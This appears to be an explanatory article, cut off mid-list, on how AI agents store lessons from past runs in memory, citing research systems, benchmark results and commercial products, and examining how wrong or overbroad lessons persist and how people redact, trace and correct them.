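# How AI agents store lessons from experience, and how people redact, trace and correct them

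## What an agent's memory is

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to do tasks that take several steps. The model receives the task and writes an action, such as a web search or a command to run. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next action, repeating this until the task ends. Agent memory is the information that the program keeps after the task ends and can add to the model's input during a later task.

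Without memory, an agent starts every task from the same place. A model's output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and on the text in its context window, the limited stretch of input it can process at one time. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and the program running the agent clears the context window when a session ends. Developers usually build and test agents that work on a task and then reset, losing whatever they learned, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues explain in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works.

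A memory store changes the text that an agent's model reads and leaves the model's weights alone. An agent without memory draws its next action $a$ from a distribution $p(a \mid x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the task plus everything the agent has seen so far in this attempt, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. With memory, it draws from $p(a \mid x, m; \theta)$, where $m$ is text that the program has fetched from the store. Writing to the store changes $m$ without retraining $\theta$, so it works even with a commercial model whose weights the developer cannot change. Mistakes are also easier to undo, because deleting a line from the store is far easier than removing a lesson from the weights. But $m$ is only text, and Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that the model treats memory files as context rather than enforced configuration, so it may read an instruction and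 still fail to follow it.

### The loop, once through

In an invented example, an office assistant agent has to order lunch for twelve people on a Friday. It tries the order form of the bakery the office likes twice, gets the same error both times, and orders from a café instead. The food comes late and costs more. A single attempt at a task, like this one, is called a run, and the full record of it (the agent's actions, its observations and the outcome) is called a trajectory.

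The program then needs a judgment of the outcome, which may come from a person's complaint, a failed software test, a fixed rule, or another call to a language model. It gives the trajectory and the judgment to a model and asks what the agent should do differently. The model writes, "The bakery takes no orders on Fridays. Use the café, and order before ten." This is a lesson, a short piece of advice that the model inferred from one or more trajectories. The program saves it in the memory store, which is the files or database outside the model.

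A week later a new lunch request comes in. The program searches the store for relevant items, a step called retrieval, and pastes the lesson into the model's input. The agent goes straight to the café at half past nine and lunch arrives on time, although the model's weights have not changed. The second run produces its own trajectory, and the process can repeat.

### What the store holds

A store can keep trajectories, facts or lessons, which differ in how far they go beyond what the agent saw. The trajectory from that first Friday is evidence that one order form returned two error messages a few minutes apart. It is also long and includes whatever else came up in the run, such as a note in the order that a colleague, Dana, has coeliac disease. A fact about a user or a project ("twelve people eat lunch on Fridays", "the tests need a local database") is short, and someone can usually check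 whether it is true. A lesson goes further than either. The agent saw one form fail on one day and wrote a rule about every Friday, so the lesson contains a guess about the cause that nothing in the run confirmed.

An agent can also store a fact that is broader than its evidence. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), gives the example of a user who picks Python for one prototype, which doesn't establish a lasting preference for Python. The overview also distinguishes between source, memory and instruction. A web page that the agent retrieves is a source, the note it extracts from the page may become memory, and a convention that a project's maintainers have approved is an instruction. Problems start when the agent treats a note as an instruction merely because the note is still in memory.

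Papers use different terms for agent memory. Ding and colleagues, like many others, borrow theirs from psychology: "episodic" for traces of past events, "semantic" for facts, and "procedural" for skills. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, complains that such borrowed frameworks have multiplied while the underlying theory is still being worked out. He nonetheless argues that what an agent keeps or discards largely determines whether it improves with experience or repeats its mistakes.

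### Files, embeddings and graphs

The simplest store is a folder of plain text files. People can open them, edit them and track their changes with the same tools they use for code. Problems tend to arise as material accumulates. According to AAIF, a memory file can gather current guidance, old decisions, debugging notes and speculation until nobody trusts the contents, even though every line is still legible.

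When a store outgrows the context window, the program has to search it, and many systems do this by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes the embedding of the current task and fetches the stored items whose embeddings are closest to it.

A request for "sandwiches for the team" can therefore bring up the bakery lesson even though the two share almost no words. But closeness in meaning is only a rough guide, and finding filenames, version numbers and error codes often requires an ordinary keyword search. The similarity calculation also doesn't test whether an item is still true, so a system can retrieve exactly what it stored and act on outdated information.

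Graph stores record people, things and the links between them, sometimes with the dates over which each link held. If Ana manages a team until March and Ben then takes over, a program can use a graph with dates to work out who manages the team now and who did in February. A flat list of notes would give the model two conflicting sentences. A graph takes more work to maintain, though, because the software has to recognise when two mentions refer to the same person and extract the right links. Some history can still be lost. In January 2026 a user of Graphiti, one such system, reported that it kept dated versions of relationships but could overwrite the attributes of the people and things they connect.

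### Three systems from 2023

Agents that write notes for themselves took roughly their present form over a few months in 2023. In March, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that attempted a task, scored the attempt, wrote a paragraph about what went wrong, and tried again with that paragraph in its input. The agent usually stored only one to three of these reflections, because models could then read so little text at once. On ALFWorld, a set of 134 text-based household chores such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato, it completed 130 over 12 trials. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials.

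A smaller experiment in the same paper measured how much a written lesson adds to a raw trajectory. On questions that required reasoning over Wikipedia passages, the agent's accuracy was 8 percentage points higher when it was given a written reflection along with its most recent trajectory than when it was given the trajectory alone.

A month later came a system with no tasks to pass or fail. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 characters into a simulated small town and gave each a "memory stream", a running list in plain English of everything the character observed. The stream also held the character's plans and its "reflections", which were broader conclusions that the model drew from recent entries. Each reflection carried pointers to the entries that supported it. To choose what a character should recall, the program scored every entry:

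$$score = recency + importance + relevance$$

The program scaled each term to run from 0 to 1. Relevance came from comparing embeddings, and importance was a score out of ten that the model gave each new entry. Before scaling, recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, leaving about 43% after a game week. Each retrieval restarted the decay, so an entry retrieved often tended to keep being retrieved, whether or not it was correct.

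Reflexion did not carry lessons from one task to another. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), published at the AAAI conference in 2024, added this ability. Its agent practised on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion's retries, and kept a searchable pool of trajectories and a numbered list of "insights" meant to apply across tasks. A model built the list by comparing failed with successful attempts and by looking for patterns among successes. It could add an insight, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new insight started with a count of two, and the program removed any that fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues took this precaution because even a successful trajectory can suggest a bad rule.

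Given one attempt at each new task, the agent solved 59% of the household chores in ALFWorld and 39% of the Wikipedia questions, while the same kind of agent without memory solved 40% and 28%. Insights helped more on the questions, where the agent scored 36% with insights alone and 31% with retrieved trajectories alone. Trajectories helped more on the chores, where success depends on the exact sequence of actions, and the agent scored 55% with trajectories alone and 50% with insights alone.

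These scores are too old to show how well current agents perform, though the designs have lasted better. The scores also vary between studies. For example, Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, or 97%, but it reached only 54% when Zhao and colleagues ran it with a different model and three retries.

### Memory in products

By late 2026 the large developers ship memory as a standard feature, and their documentation describes forms similar to those in the 2023 papers. Claude Code keeps two kinds of file. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions. The model writes the second kind, called "auto memory", which holds notes about the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work, and where to look things up. The notes are plain text files on the user's machine. At the start of each conversation the program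 loads an index of them, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the model opens the longer notes when it needs them.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, similarly turns earlier sessions into local files, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. OpenAI advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a checked-in document instead. ChatGPT may draw on a wider range of sources, including past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though the summary may leave things out.

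GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives its Copilot agents a store of facts about each repository (a project's collection of code), such as its coding conventions. In March 2026, it turned this feature on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers. The announcement, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (GitHub, 2026), promises that Copilot checks each memory against the current code so that it never uses stale or inaccurate context. "Never" is a strong word for the mechanism GitHub (2026) described in an engineering post two months earlier. The agent checks the code a memory cites and is encouraged to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the memory, but it might not do so. GitHub also deletes facts and preferences that go unused for 28 days.

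These descriptions suggest that commercial products mostly store facts and preferences. Lessons in the stricter sense, drawn from how a run turned out, are less prominent. Claude Code's notes on corrections come close, with the user acting as the evaluator.

### Why a wrong entry is worse than a wrong answer

Suppose the bakery was closed that Friday for a public holiday but takes orders on all other Fridays. If the agent had told someone "the bakery doesn't deliver on Fridays" but not stored the claim, the error would have affected only one lunch, and the next session would have started without it. Because the agent stored the claim, the office pays café prices every Friday from then on.

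Worse, nothing in the loop is likely to expose the mistake. Lunch arrives on time each week, so every run looks like a success, and a system that counts votes for each lesson might well give this one another vote. The agent no longer opens the bakery's order form, so it never sees the evidence that would prove the lesson wrong. It may even write new lessons that build on the old one. Inspecting the current request does not help, because nothing is wrong with it. Ding and colleagues point out that, in persistent agents generally, filtering the current prompt cannot repair a fault already in the store. They also find that research has concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it, or giving it up.

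Five terms describe most of what people can do about such an entry. Redaction removes or masks sensitive details, such as Dana's diagnosis. Local redaction does this on the user's own machine before a record goes to an outside model or a hosted or shared store. Source attribution, or provenance, attaches a record to each item of where it came from and how it has changed. Here, a suspicious colleague could use that record to trace the entry to a single run on a public holiday. Quarantine holds a doubtful item for inspection and keeps it out of ordinary retrieval. Correction replaces a wrong item with a right one, sometimes keeping the old version as history. Deletion erases an item so that nobody can retrieve or recover it.

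Products sometimes use these words more loosely. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the code editor's agent to "forget" a memory stored in the cloud only votes it down. The user has to go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently.

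## How lessons are written, merged and retrieved

An agent that does hundreds of tasks writes hundreds of lessons, many of them near-copies, so a program has to merge some of them and pick which ones the model reads at a given time. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe how they built such a pipeline at IBM, measured it and put it into the company's products, and they are unusually frank about what broke. The pipeline is part of altk-evolve, an open-source library for agents that learn from their own runs.

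The team first read hundreds of trajectories and found that the agents rarely failed because they lacked knowledge. An agent would know an API (the commands one program uses to operate another, such as a mail or payment service) but read only part of the results, or know that the user had contacts but pick the wrong one. Mistakes like these recur, so a note about one has a fair chance of being useful again.

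To test whether the notes helped, the team used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine applications, including email, payments, music and shopping, with 457 APIs and about a hundred fictional people. The agent does each task by writing and running Python code, and an automatic evaluator checks the result. The main test set has 168 tasks, grouped into scenarios that typically have three variants each. Task completion is the share of tasks that pass every check. Scenario completion, a stricter measure, is the share of scenarios in which the agent passes every variant.

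### Writing the lessons

The team ran the agent on AppWorld's training and development tasks, which are separate from the test tasks, and kept every trajectory, including failures. For each trajectory, the same model that ran the agent wrote one to three lessons, which are short instructions about what to do differently next time. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, 147 trajectories yielded 290 lessons, 228 from successful runs and 62 from failed ones. The model later merged these lessons. IBM wanted an agent that could improve from its own logs, so the team used no stronger model as a teacher and no human labels.

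Each lesson carries a label for success or failure, which the program takes from AppWorld's evaluator and never from the model's own account of the run. Few real deployments have such an evaluator. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier IBM pipeline that, when no verdict was available, inferred the outcome from the agent's reflections during the run, such as a remark that something had gone wrong.

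*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) relies entirely on a model's judgment. After each run, the model behind the agent reads the task and the trajectory and decides whether the run succeeded. It then writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. On shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, its verdicts on success were right 72.7% of the time.

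Errors in judging seem to have had little effect on the agent's overall success. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping some of the true labels, and the agent's success rate stayed about the same for judges that were right between 70% and 90% of the time. But that rate is an average over many tasks, and it can stay steady even when particular lessons are wrong, as when a model mistakes a failed run for a success and writes down why the failing approach works.

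Failed runs are worth keeping because they also provide useful lessons. The ReasoningBank agent completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

A successful run can also contain a mistake worth recording. In an example from Fang and colleagues, an agent empties a shopping cart one item at a time although a single command would do it, and their pipeline turns this into an "optimization tip". If a checkout fails because the account has no payment method, and the agent adds one and tries again, the pipeline writes a "recovery tip". It writes "strategy tips" from clean runs.

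The same pipeline can split a trajectory into phases, such as logging in, fetching data and processing it, and write two to four lessons about each phase. The split is meant to make lessons reusable across tasks. A lesson about a whole Spotify task is of little use to an agent that has to change a phone alarm, but both tasks begin with a login, so a lesson about logging in could help with either.

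### Merging 290 lessons into 191

If an agent learns the same lesson about reading long lists from five tasks, its store will contain five versions of that lesson. A program that fetches the five closest matches may then return only those five. Jayaram and colleagues therefore regard merging as a requirement for retrieval, not just a way to save space.

Their program compares embeddings to group lessons that look alike. It then asks the model to merge lessons within a group, but only where following one would amount to following the other. Each surviving lesson (the team calls these "guidelines") carries a support count, which is the number of original lessons that went into it. If the model leaves a lesson out of its answer, the program copies that lesson over unchanged. The counts must therefore add up to the number of lessons at the start. Writing $s_i$ for the support of lesson $i$, the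 DeepSeek store satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{191} s_i = 290$$

Of those 191 lessons, 144 had a support of one, meaning the model had written them once and found nothing to merge them with. The other 47 combined the remaining 146 original lessons, about three each.

The earlier pipeline merged lessons more freely. It combined lessons that covered different aspects of a job, and when two lessons contradicted each other, it preferred the one from a successful run. The drawback is that this rule would always favor the bakery lesson over one that contradicted it, because every Friday order from the café succeeded.

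When IBM first tried merging lessons for altk-evolve, it asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules. The model produced twelve, which read well and raised DeepSeek's task completion by 2.9 percentage points. The full set of 191 raised it by 9.5 points, a difference of eleven tasks. The team attributes this difference to the 144 lessons with a support of one, meaning that each came up only once. A model asked to summarise drops such lessons because they are rare, but a test set contains many situations that come up only once. The team therefore made lossless merging the default.

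Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a more sudden loss. They studied an agent that rewrote its entire memory after every task. After 60 tasks, the memory was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the agent cut the memory to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no memory.

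Their own system, ACE, keeps a "playbook", a list of short entries, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. One model call attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or amended entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so no model can rewrite the whole playbook or discard the other entries. The playbook keeps growing, apart from a step that removes near-duplicates, and the agent reads all of it. On AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average of task and scenario scores from 42.4% to 59.4%.

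ReasoningBank is simpler still and appends new items without merging them. Ouyang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the value of the items themselves. However, they tested it on only a few hundred tasks at a time, and if an agent worked for months, an append-only store would presumably have the same problem with duplicates that IBM had.

Merging can also destroy the data attached to a lesson. When the IBM team moved its research code into the library, it found that an earlier version of the merging step had rebuilt each lesson's record from a fixed list of fields. This deleted anything not on the list, including the support count and a tag that another team was relying on. A separate bug inflated the support count whenever the model named the same lesson twice in one merge, and an automated code reviewer spotted it before any person did. Neither bug changed the wording of a lesson,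 so the store would have looked fine to anyone reading it. The program now reports total support before and after each merge, and an automatic test fails if support has gone missing. The same kind of loss would make it harder to trace a lesson to its source, as well as to rank it.

### Choosing what the agent reads

altk-evolve can give the agent every lesson in the store or retrieve a selection. A selection starts with a core, which consists of all lessons with a support of three or more and goes into every task. The program then adds the lessons whose source task most resembles the current task, leaving out any that repeat the core or each other. It compares tasks with tasks and ignores the wording of the lesson. Lessons that miss the cut stay in the store.

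In one example from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants, an assistant had to file an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, a photo format. It tried to submit the claim before converting the photo and ended up calling the submission command twice, which can create a duplicate claim. The library produced a lesson from that trajectory about converting receipts before submission. When a different employee's claim came with a receipt in TIFF, another image format, the library retrieved the lesson. The assistant converted the file to PDF and submitted once, taking 10 steps instead of 13. Jayaram and colleagues call this a single illustration.

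Fang and colleagues tested how strictly to select lessons, using GPT-4.1, which completed 69.6% of AppWorld's test tasks and 50.0% of its scenarios without memory. With lessons about phases of tasks, chosen by an embedding search, the agent completed 73.8% of tasks and 57.1% of scenarios. When a language model chose the lessons, the agent completed 73.2% and 64.3%. That is one fewer task but four more scenarios out of 56, so the case for the extra model call depends on consistency across variants and isn't very strong. When the lessons came from only the three most similar past tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no memory. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit shut out useful advice.

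Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite. Their agent did best when it retrieved items from a single past task. Its success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% to 46.0% with items from two past tasks, and to 44.4% with items from four. Even with four, the agent did better than with no memory, but the extra advice made it fail about ten more of the 187 tasks than it did with one.

### How much memory a model can use

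Jayaram and colleagues had expected memory to help each model roughly in proportion to its room for improvement. They tested six models on AppWorld, each using lessons it had written itself. The figures below show the percentage of test tasks each model completed, with the number of lessons in brackets.

| Model | No memory | All lessons | Best setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 (207) | 95.2 (207) |
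| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | not run | 94.6 (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (72) | 87.5 (72) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 (191) | 89.3 (191) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 (87) | 64.6 (87) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 (199) | 55.4 (about 29) |

DeepSeek kept improving as the team added lessons, from 79.8% with none to 82.7% with 12, 83.9% with 19, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. Each step is a gain of only a few tasks, but the total gain is 16 tasks. Scenario completion rose from 64.3% to 80.4%. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 39.9% with no lessons and 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, but 55.4% with a selection of about 29.

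The likely reason is that most of the lessons in a store are irrelevant to the current task. An agent that receives all 199 rereads them at every step, and the model has to work out which two or three apply. DeepSeek evidently can, but a weaker model may follow advice that doesn't apply or lose track of the task among the instructions, so it helps if a program discards most of the lessons beforehand. Zhang and colleagues designed ACE on the assumption that models can find what is relevant in a long context without help, and the IBM results support that assumption for strong models.

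The evidence on weak models is more limited than the IBM team's confident phrase "a property of the model" suggests. It comes mainly from one model, and the gap between 51.2% and 55.4% is seven tasks. The higher figure is the mean of two runs, and the lower is from a single run. The team had also used up AppWorld's development tasks to write lessons, so it chose the best setting by looking at the test scores, which inflates that setting's result. And when IBM ran ACE on gpt-oss-120b, the agent read the whole playbook at every step and still scored 54.8%, about as well as with the 29 selected lessons. That fits poorly with the view that a weak model needs less to read, although ACE's agent had a different prompt with more worked examples, which could explain the score.

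IBM tested Opus with only the compressed set of twelve lessons, so it is also unclear whether the full set would have helped Opus more, as it did DeepSeek, or made no difference.

Another test supports the pattern for strong models. The team added memory to CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, running on the model GLM-5.3-Flash, and ran each setting twice. Task completion was 87.8% without memory, 88.4% with the 29 lessons that had the highest support, and 93.2% with all 164.

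Memory helps most on tasks that an agent can almost complete without it. On AppWorld's middle difficulty tier, DeepSeek's scenario completion rose from 62.5% to 93.8% with memory. On the hardest tier, gpt-oss-120b rose from 4.8% to 9.5%, or one more scenario. On the library's page, agenttoolkit claims a gain of 8.9 points on AppWorld, but a single number doesn't show how much the results vary. The gains in the table range from 0 to 15.5 points.

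Developers pay for models by the token, and the full set of lessons increased DeepSeek's token use by 78%. Using only the 47 lessons with a support of at least two raised the cost by 27% and gave 5.9 of the full set's 9.5-point gain. altk-evolve now uses retrieval by default, because an agent with too much memory performs worse without any warning.

### The pagination lesson

A service usually returns a long list, such as a user's emails, one page at a time, so a program requesting the list needs a way to tell when it has reached the last page. The model wrote the same lesson about this for many of the IBM agent's runs: "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned." Under this rule, the program stops after the first page that isn't full.

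That's correct for an agent that knows how many items make a full page. This agent assumed 20, but the API's default was 5. When the first page came back with 5 items, the agent concluded that the page wasn't full and requested no more. It never saw the rest of the list, and failed a task that it had passed without memory. Nothing in this sequence would trigger an error message, because the API did what the agent asked.

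The team rewrote the lesson by hand to say "pass an explicit page limit and loop until a page comes back empty," so the agent no longer has to guess the default limit. The agent then completed the task again, and completion on the hardest tier rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The published percentages imply that the tier has 63 tasks, so the rise is four tasks. The team treats differences of under about five tasks as noise. There is stronger evidence for the repair in the steps by which the old wording made the agent stop early, because they can be traced and the new wording prevents them.

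The faulty lesson had high support. Jayaram and colleagues had assumed that a lesson was safe to trust if many runs produced it independently, but they concluded that support measures recurrence, not correctness. The runs may not be very independent, because the same model acted in all of them and wrote all the lessons. If it habitually assumes the page size without checking, every repetition adds one to the count. High support also makes the error more harmful, because it places the lesson in the core that the program adds to every task.

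The team did not change any of the system's automatic behavior in response. altk-evolve still cannot record that a later run contradicted a lesson, or that a lesson is outdated or harmful. Jayaram and colleagues now consider this ability the most important missing part, and would not leave a memory system running unattended without it.

### Votes, counters and dates

Other systems do have a similar mechanism, such as ExpeL's votes against an insight or ACE's harmful counter, but it works only if the agent or an evaluator notices the harm. An agent that has read one page of five emails and believes it has read them all has no reason to mark the pagination lesson as harmful unless an evaluator tells it that the task failed.

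On AppWorld, ACE did nearly as well without the correct answers (57.2%) as with them (59.4%), because the agent could see whether its code ran or crashed. On financial documents, where the agent had no such signal, the results were mixed. When it learned as it went along without correct answers, its accuracy at labelling items in company filings fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, but its accuracy on a set of financial calculations rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues warn that without reliable feedback, misleading signals can pollute the playbook.

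Services that remember conversations tend to favor the most recent information instead. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers one called Agent Memory, which its documentation still listed as a private beta in June 2026. According to Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*, a model reads each conversation, extracts separate items and sorts them into facts, events, instructions and tasks. Facts and instructions also get a topic key, such as "editor preference". When a new fact or instruction has the same key as an old one, the program marks the old one as superseded and keeps it as history, but recall returns the latest version. Events accumulate, since two things that happened don't contradict each other. The service also stores the raw messages word for word.

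Replacing older entries with newer ones makes sense for facts about a person. If a user switches editors, the old preference is out of date, but a support count would still favor it, because the old editor might have come up in fifty conversations and the new one in two. A newer procedure, however, isn't necessarily better. If the IBM store had used topic keys, the repaired pagination lesson would have replaced the faulty one, and the next run that rediscovered the faulty rule would have replaced the repair. The scheme also depends on a model giving both versions the same key.

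Cloudflare's search is more elaborate than IBM's. InfoQ (2026) reports that the service runs five searches at once: by full text, by exact topic key, through the raw messages, by embedding, and by writing a hypothetical answer and looking for stored items that resemble it. The hypothetical answer helps when the question and the stored memory use different words. The service then merges the five ranked lists into one. A verifier also runs eight checks on each item before the service classifies it.

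### Telling whether a lesson helped

Adding a lesson and rerunning the tasks may not show whether the lesson helped, because results on individual tasks can change even between identical runs. The IBM team set the models' temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model choose its most probable output each time, and fixed the random seed. It expected identical runs to give comparable results. The totals were comparable, but about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from pass to fail or vice versa between identical DeepSeek runs.

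So nearly one task in five can change its outcome with no change to the memory. If a task that used to fail passes after a new lesson is added, that single pass is weak evidence that the lesson helped, and a system that credits or blames lessons after each run will often be reacting to chance. Similarity scores don't help identify useful lessons either. Tasks that improved with memory resembled the source tasks of their retrieved lessons about as closely as tasks that got worse (0.463 and 0.468 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match).

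Jayaram and colleagues at IBM nearly published two misleading comparisons of their memory system with ACE. On gpt-oss-120b, their system initially scored 1.2 points higher, but they called the result a tie after repeating a run. Their system did use only a seventh as many tokens. On DeepSeek, IBM's agent completed 89.3% of the tasks and ACE's completed 80.4%, but the two agents had different prompts. Without memory, they completed 79.8% and 72.0%, so memory added 9.5 points to IBM's score and 8.4 to ACE's.

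An earlier test had misled the team in the opposite direction when it showed no significant effect from memory in CUGA on 50 tasks. The team later learned that the agent had saved no new lessons, because one part of the code never called the function that writes to the store. Nothing had crashed, and nothing in the logs indicated a problem. The team now recommends checking that the number of entries in the store increases.

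## How a stored lesson comes to mislead

An agent usually gets one label, success or failure, for a whole run. If it fails after 20 actions, it may have made one mistake at the third action, two mistakes that did harm only in combination, or no mistake because a website was broken. The label does little to distinguish these cases. Rerunning the task with one action changed could help find the cause, but it would take several reruns because results can vary even when nothing is changed. ExpeL comes closest to this by comparing failed and successful attempts, but two attempts usually differ in more than one action. In practice, a model reads the trajectory and picks a plausible explanation, so every lesson includes a guess about the cause.

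The bakery lesson could go wrong in five ways. It is false if the bakery was closed that Friday for a holiday and takes orders on all other Fridays. It is out of date if the bakery used to refuse Friday orders but began taking them in June. It is too broad if the bakery refuses only large Friday orders and the lesson leaves out the size. It may be accurate but misapplied, for example if the program retrieves it for a request to a different bakery. Finally, the agent may trust a true and relevant lesson over better evidence. Suppose the agent has learned that the café delivers within two hours, which it nearly always does. Today a notice on the order page warns of long delays, but the agent relies on its memory and orders at ten anyway.

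A person can fix a false, outdated or overbroad lesson by editing it. IBM's pagination lesson was overbroad because it worked only if the agent knew the page size. Editing does little when an agent misapplies a lesson or gives it more weight than the evidence, because the text is already correct. Attackers can also plant lessons, but all the failures below can happen without an attacker.

### Faulty lessons from correct solutions

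An agent can store misleading lessons even when it learns only from correct solutions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind ACE) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model had solved all 19 without memory. It then went through the same puzzles with their correct solutions, updating its stored lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 52.6% of the puzzles. The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, which looks like a mistake for the success rate.

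When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update, it kept solving every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from rewriting the lessons one puzzle at a time.

A larger repeat used 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory at least sometimes. Over ten runs, it solved an average of 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% after one pass of lesson-writing and 38.5% after ten. After the tenth pass, it failed 13 of the 33 in all ten runs. That count probably overstates the harm, because the puzzles were chosen for being solvable without memory, and the model might have failed a few of them in a new set of runs without memory too. This selection doesn't bias the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%.

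Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three causes. The model grouped puzzles that had no common structure. It left out the conditions under which a lesson held, so a rule learned from one kind of puzzle interfered with solving related kinds. And when many tasks in the stream were nearly identical, the lessons applied to little beyond those tasks.

The decline comes later with stronger models. In a 400-step test, a coding agent had full control of its memory, including revising and deleting entries. Using GPT-5.5, it scored 78% without memory, while with memory it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro, it scored 28% without memory, while with memory it peaked at 40% and ended at 18%. According to the paper, every model ended at or below its score without memory, but the paper's own figures show that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory and ended at 48% with it, after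 a peak of 58%.

IBM's lessons may have avoided this decline because they came from a fixed set of runs, and no model kept rewriting them as new tasks came in.

### Agents follow the examples they retrieve

An agent can keep raw trajectories instead of rewriting them, but these can mislead it too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store each past task with their own output and use the closest matches to a new task as worked examples. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identifies the type of attack in network traffic. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and started with 100 to 180 examples.

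For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the retrieved task was to the new one and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. They compared the hospital agent's outputs using a program that detects plagiarised code. As the store filled with closer matches, the agents' outputs became more similar to the stored ones. The team calls this experience-following and also saw it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

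The correlation alone doesn't show copying, because similar tasks ought to have similar answers. It also compares running averages, which tend to move together whenever both drift in one direction. In a more convincing experiment, the team replaced the driving agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent retrieved the same records as before but did better straight away. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap between the versions with original and corrected paths widened as it worked through more tasks. This is what one would expect if each bad path became an example for later ones, a process the paper calls error propagation.

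The team then varied what the agents could store and delete. With a "model judge", a language model decided which outputs were good enough to keep. With an "answer key", the program compared each output with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
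| Starting examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Model judge | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Model judge, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Answer key, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

The hospital and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Even a crude judge, which was only the model's own signal that the task was finished, helped the hospital agent a great deal.

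The deletion rule in the table looks at how later tasks turned out. If the agent has retrieved a record $n$ times, and $u_j$ is the score of the $j$-th task that used it, the program deletes the record when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j \le \beta$$

provided that $n$ has passed a minimum of about five. The threshold $\beta$ for the hospital agent was 0.7 with the answer key and 0.3 with the model judge. Deletion helped all three agents when the scores came from the answer key, but with a model's scores it made two of them worse, partly because the judge threw away good examples. The rule also runs into the problem of the single label again. The hospital agent reads four records per task, and all four share the credit or blame for the result.

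Some of the deleted records were correct, but their outputs were of little use for the new task, even though it looked much like the task they came from. This is the simplest form of misapplication. A variant that also deleted rarely used records cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and left its accuracy at 42.9%, so most of the stored records evidently weren't helping.

### Tracing one error through a conversation

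A success rate doesn't show where an error remains between the times it does harm. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into conversations and tracked those errors. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns, with a language model playing the user. Each concerned one of six kinds of information, such as the user's preferences, plans or routines. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's reply with one of two versions, which were as similar as possible except that one contained a false claim.

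The false reply can affect later answers either because the memory program stores it or because the user believes it. A user who hears that the bakery takes no Friday orders might ask which other day would suit, and that question repeats the error even if the program never stored it. To separate these two effects, the team ran each conversation four times, passing the false reply to the memory program, to the simulated user, to both, or to neither.

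At each of the next 12 turns they took four measurements:

- whether the memory still contained the error;
- whether the assistant's ordinary reply stated it or relied on it;
- whether the assistant gave the false answer to a direct question about the fact;
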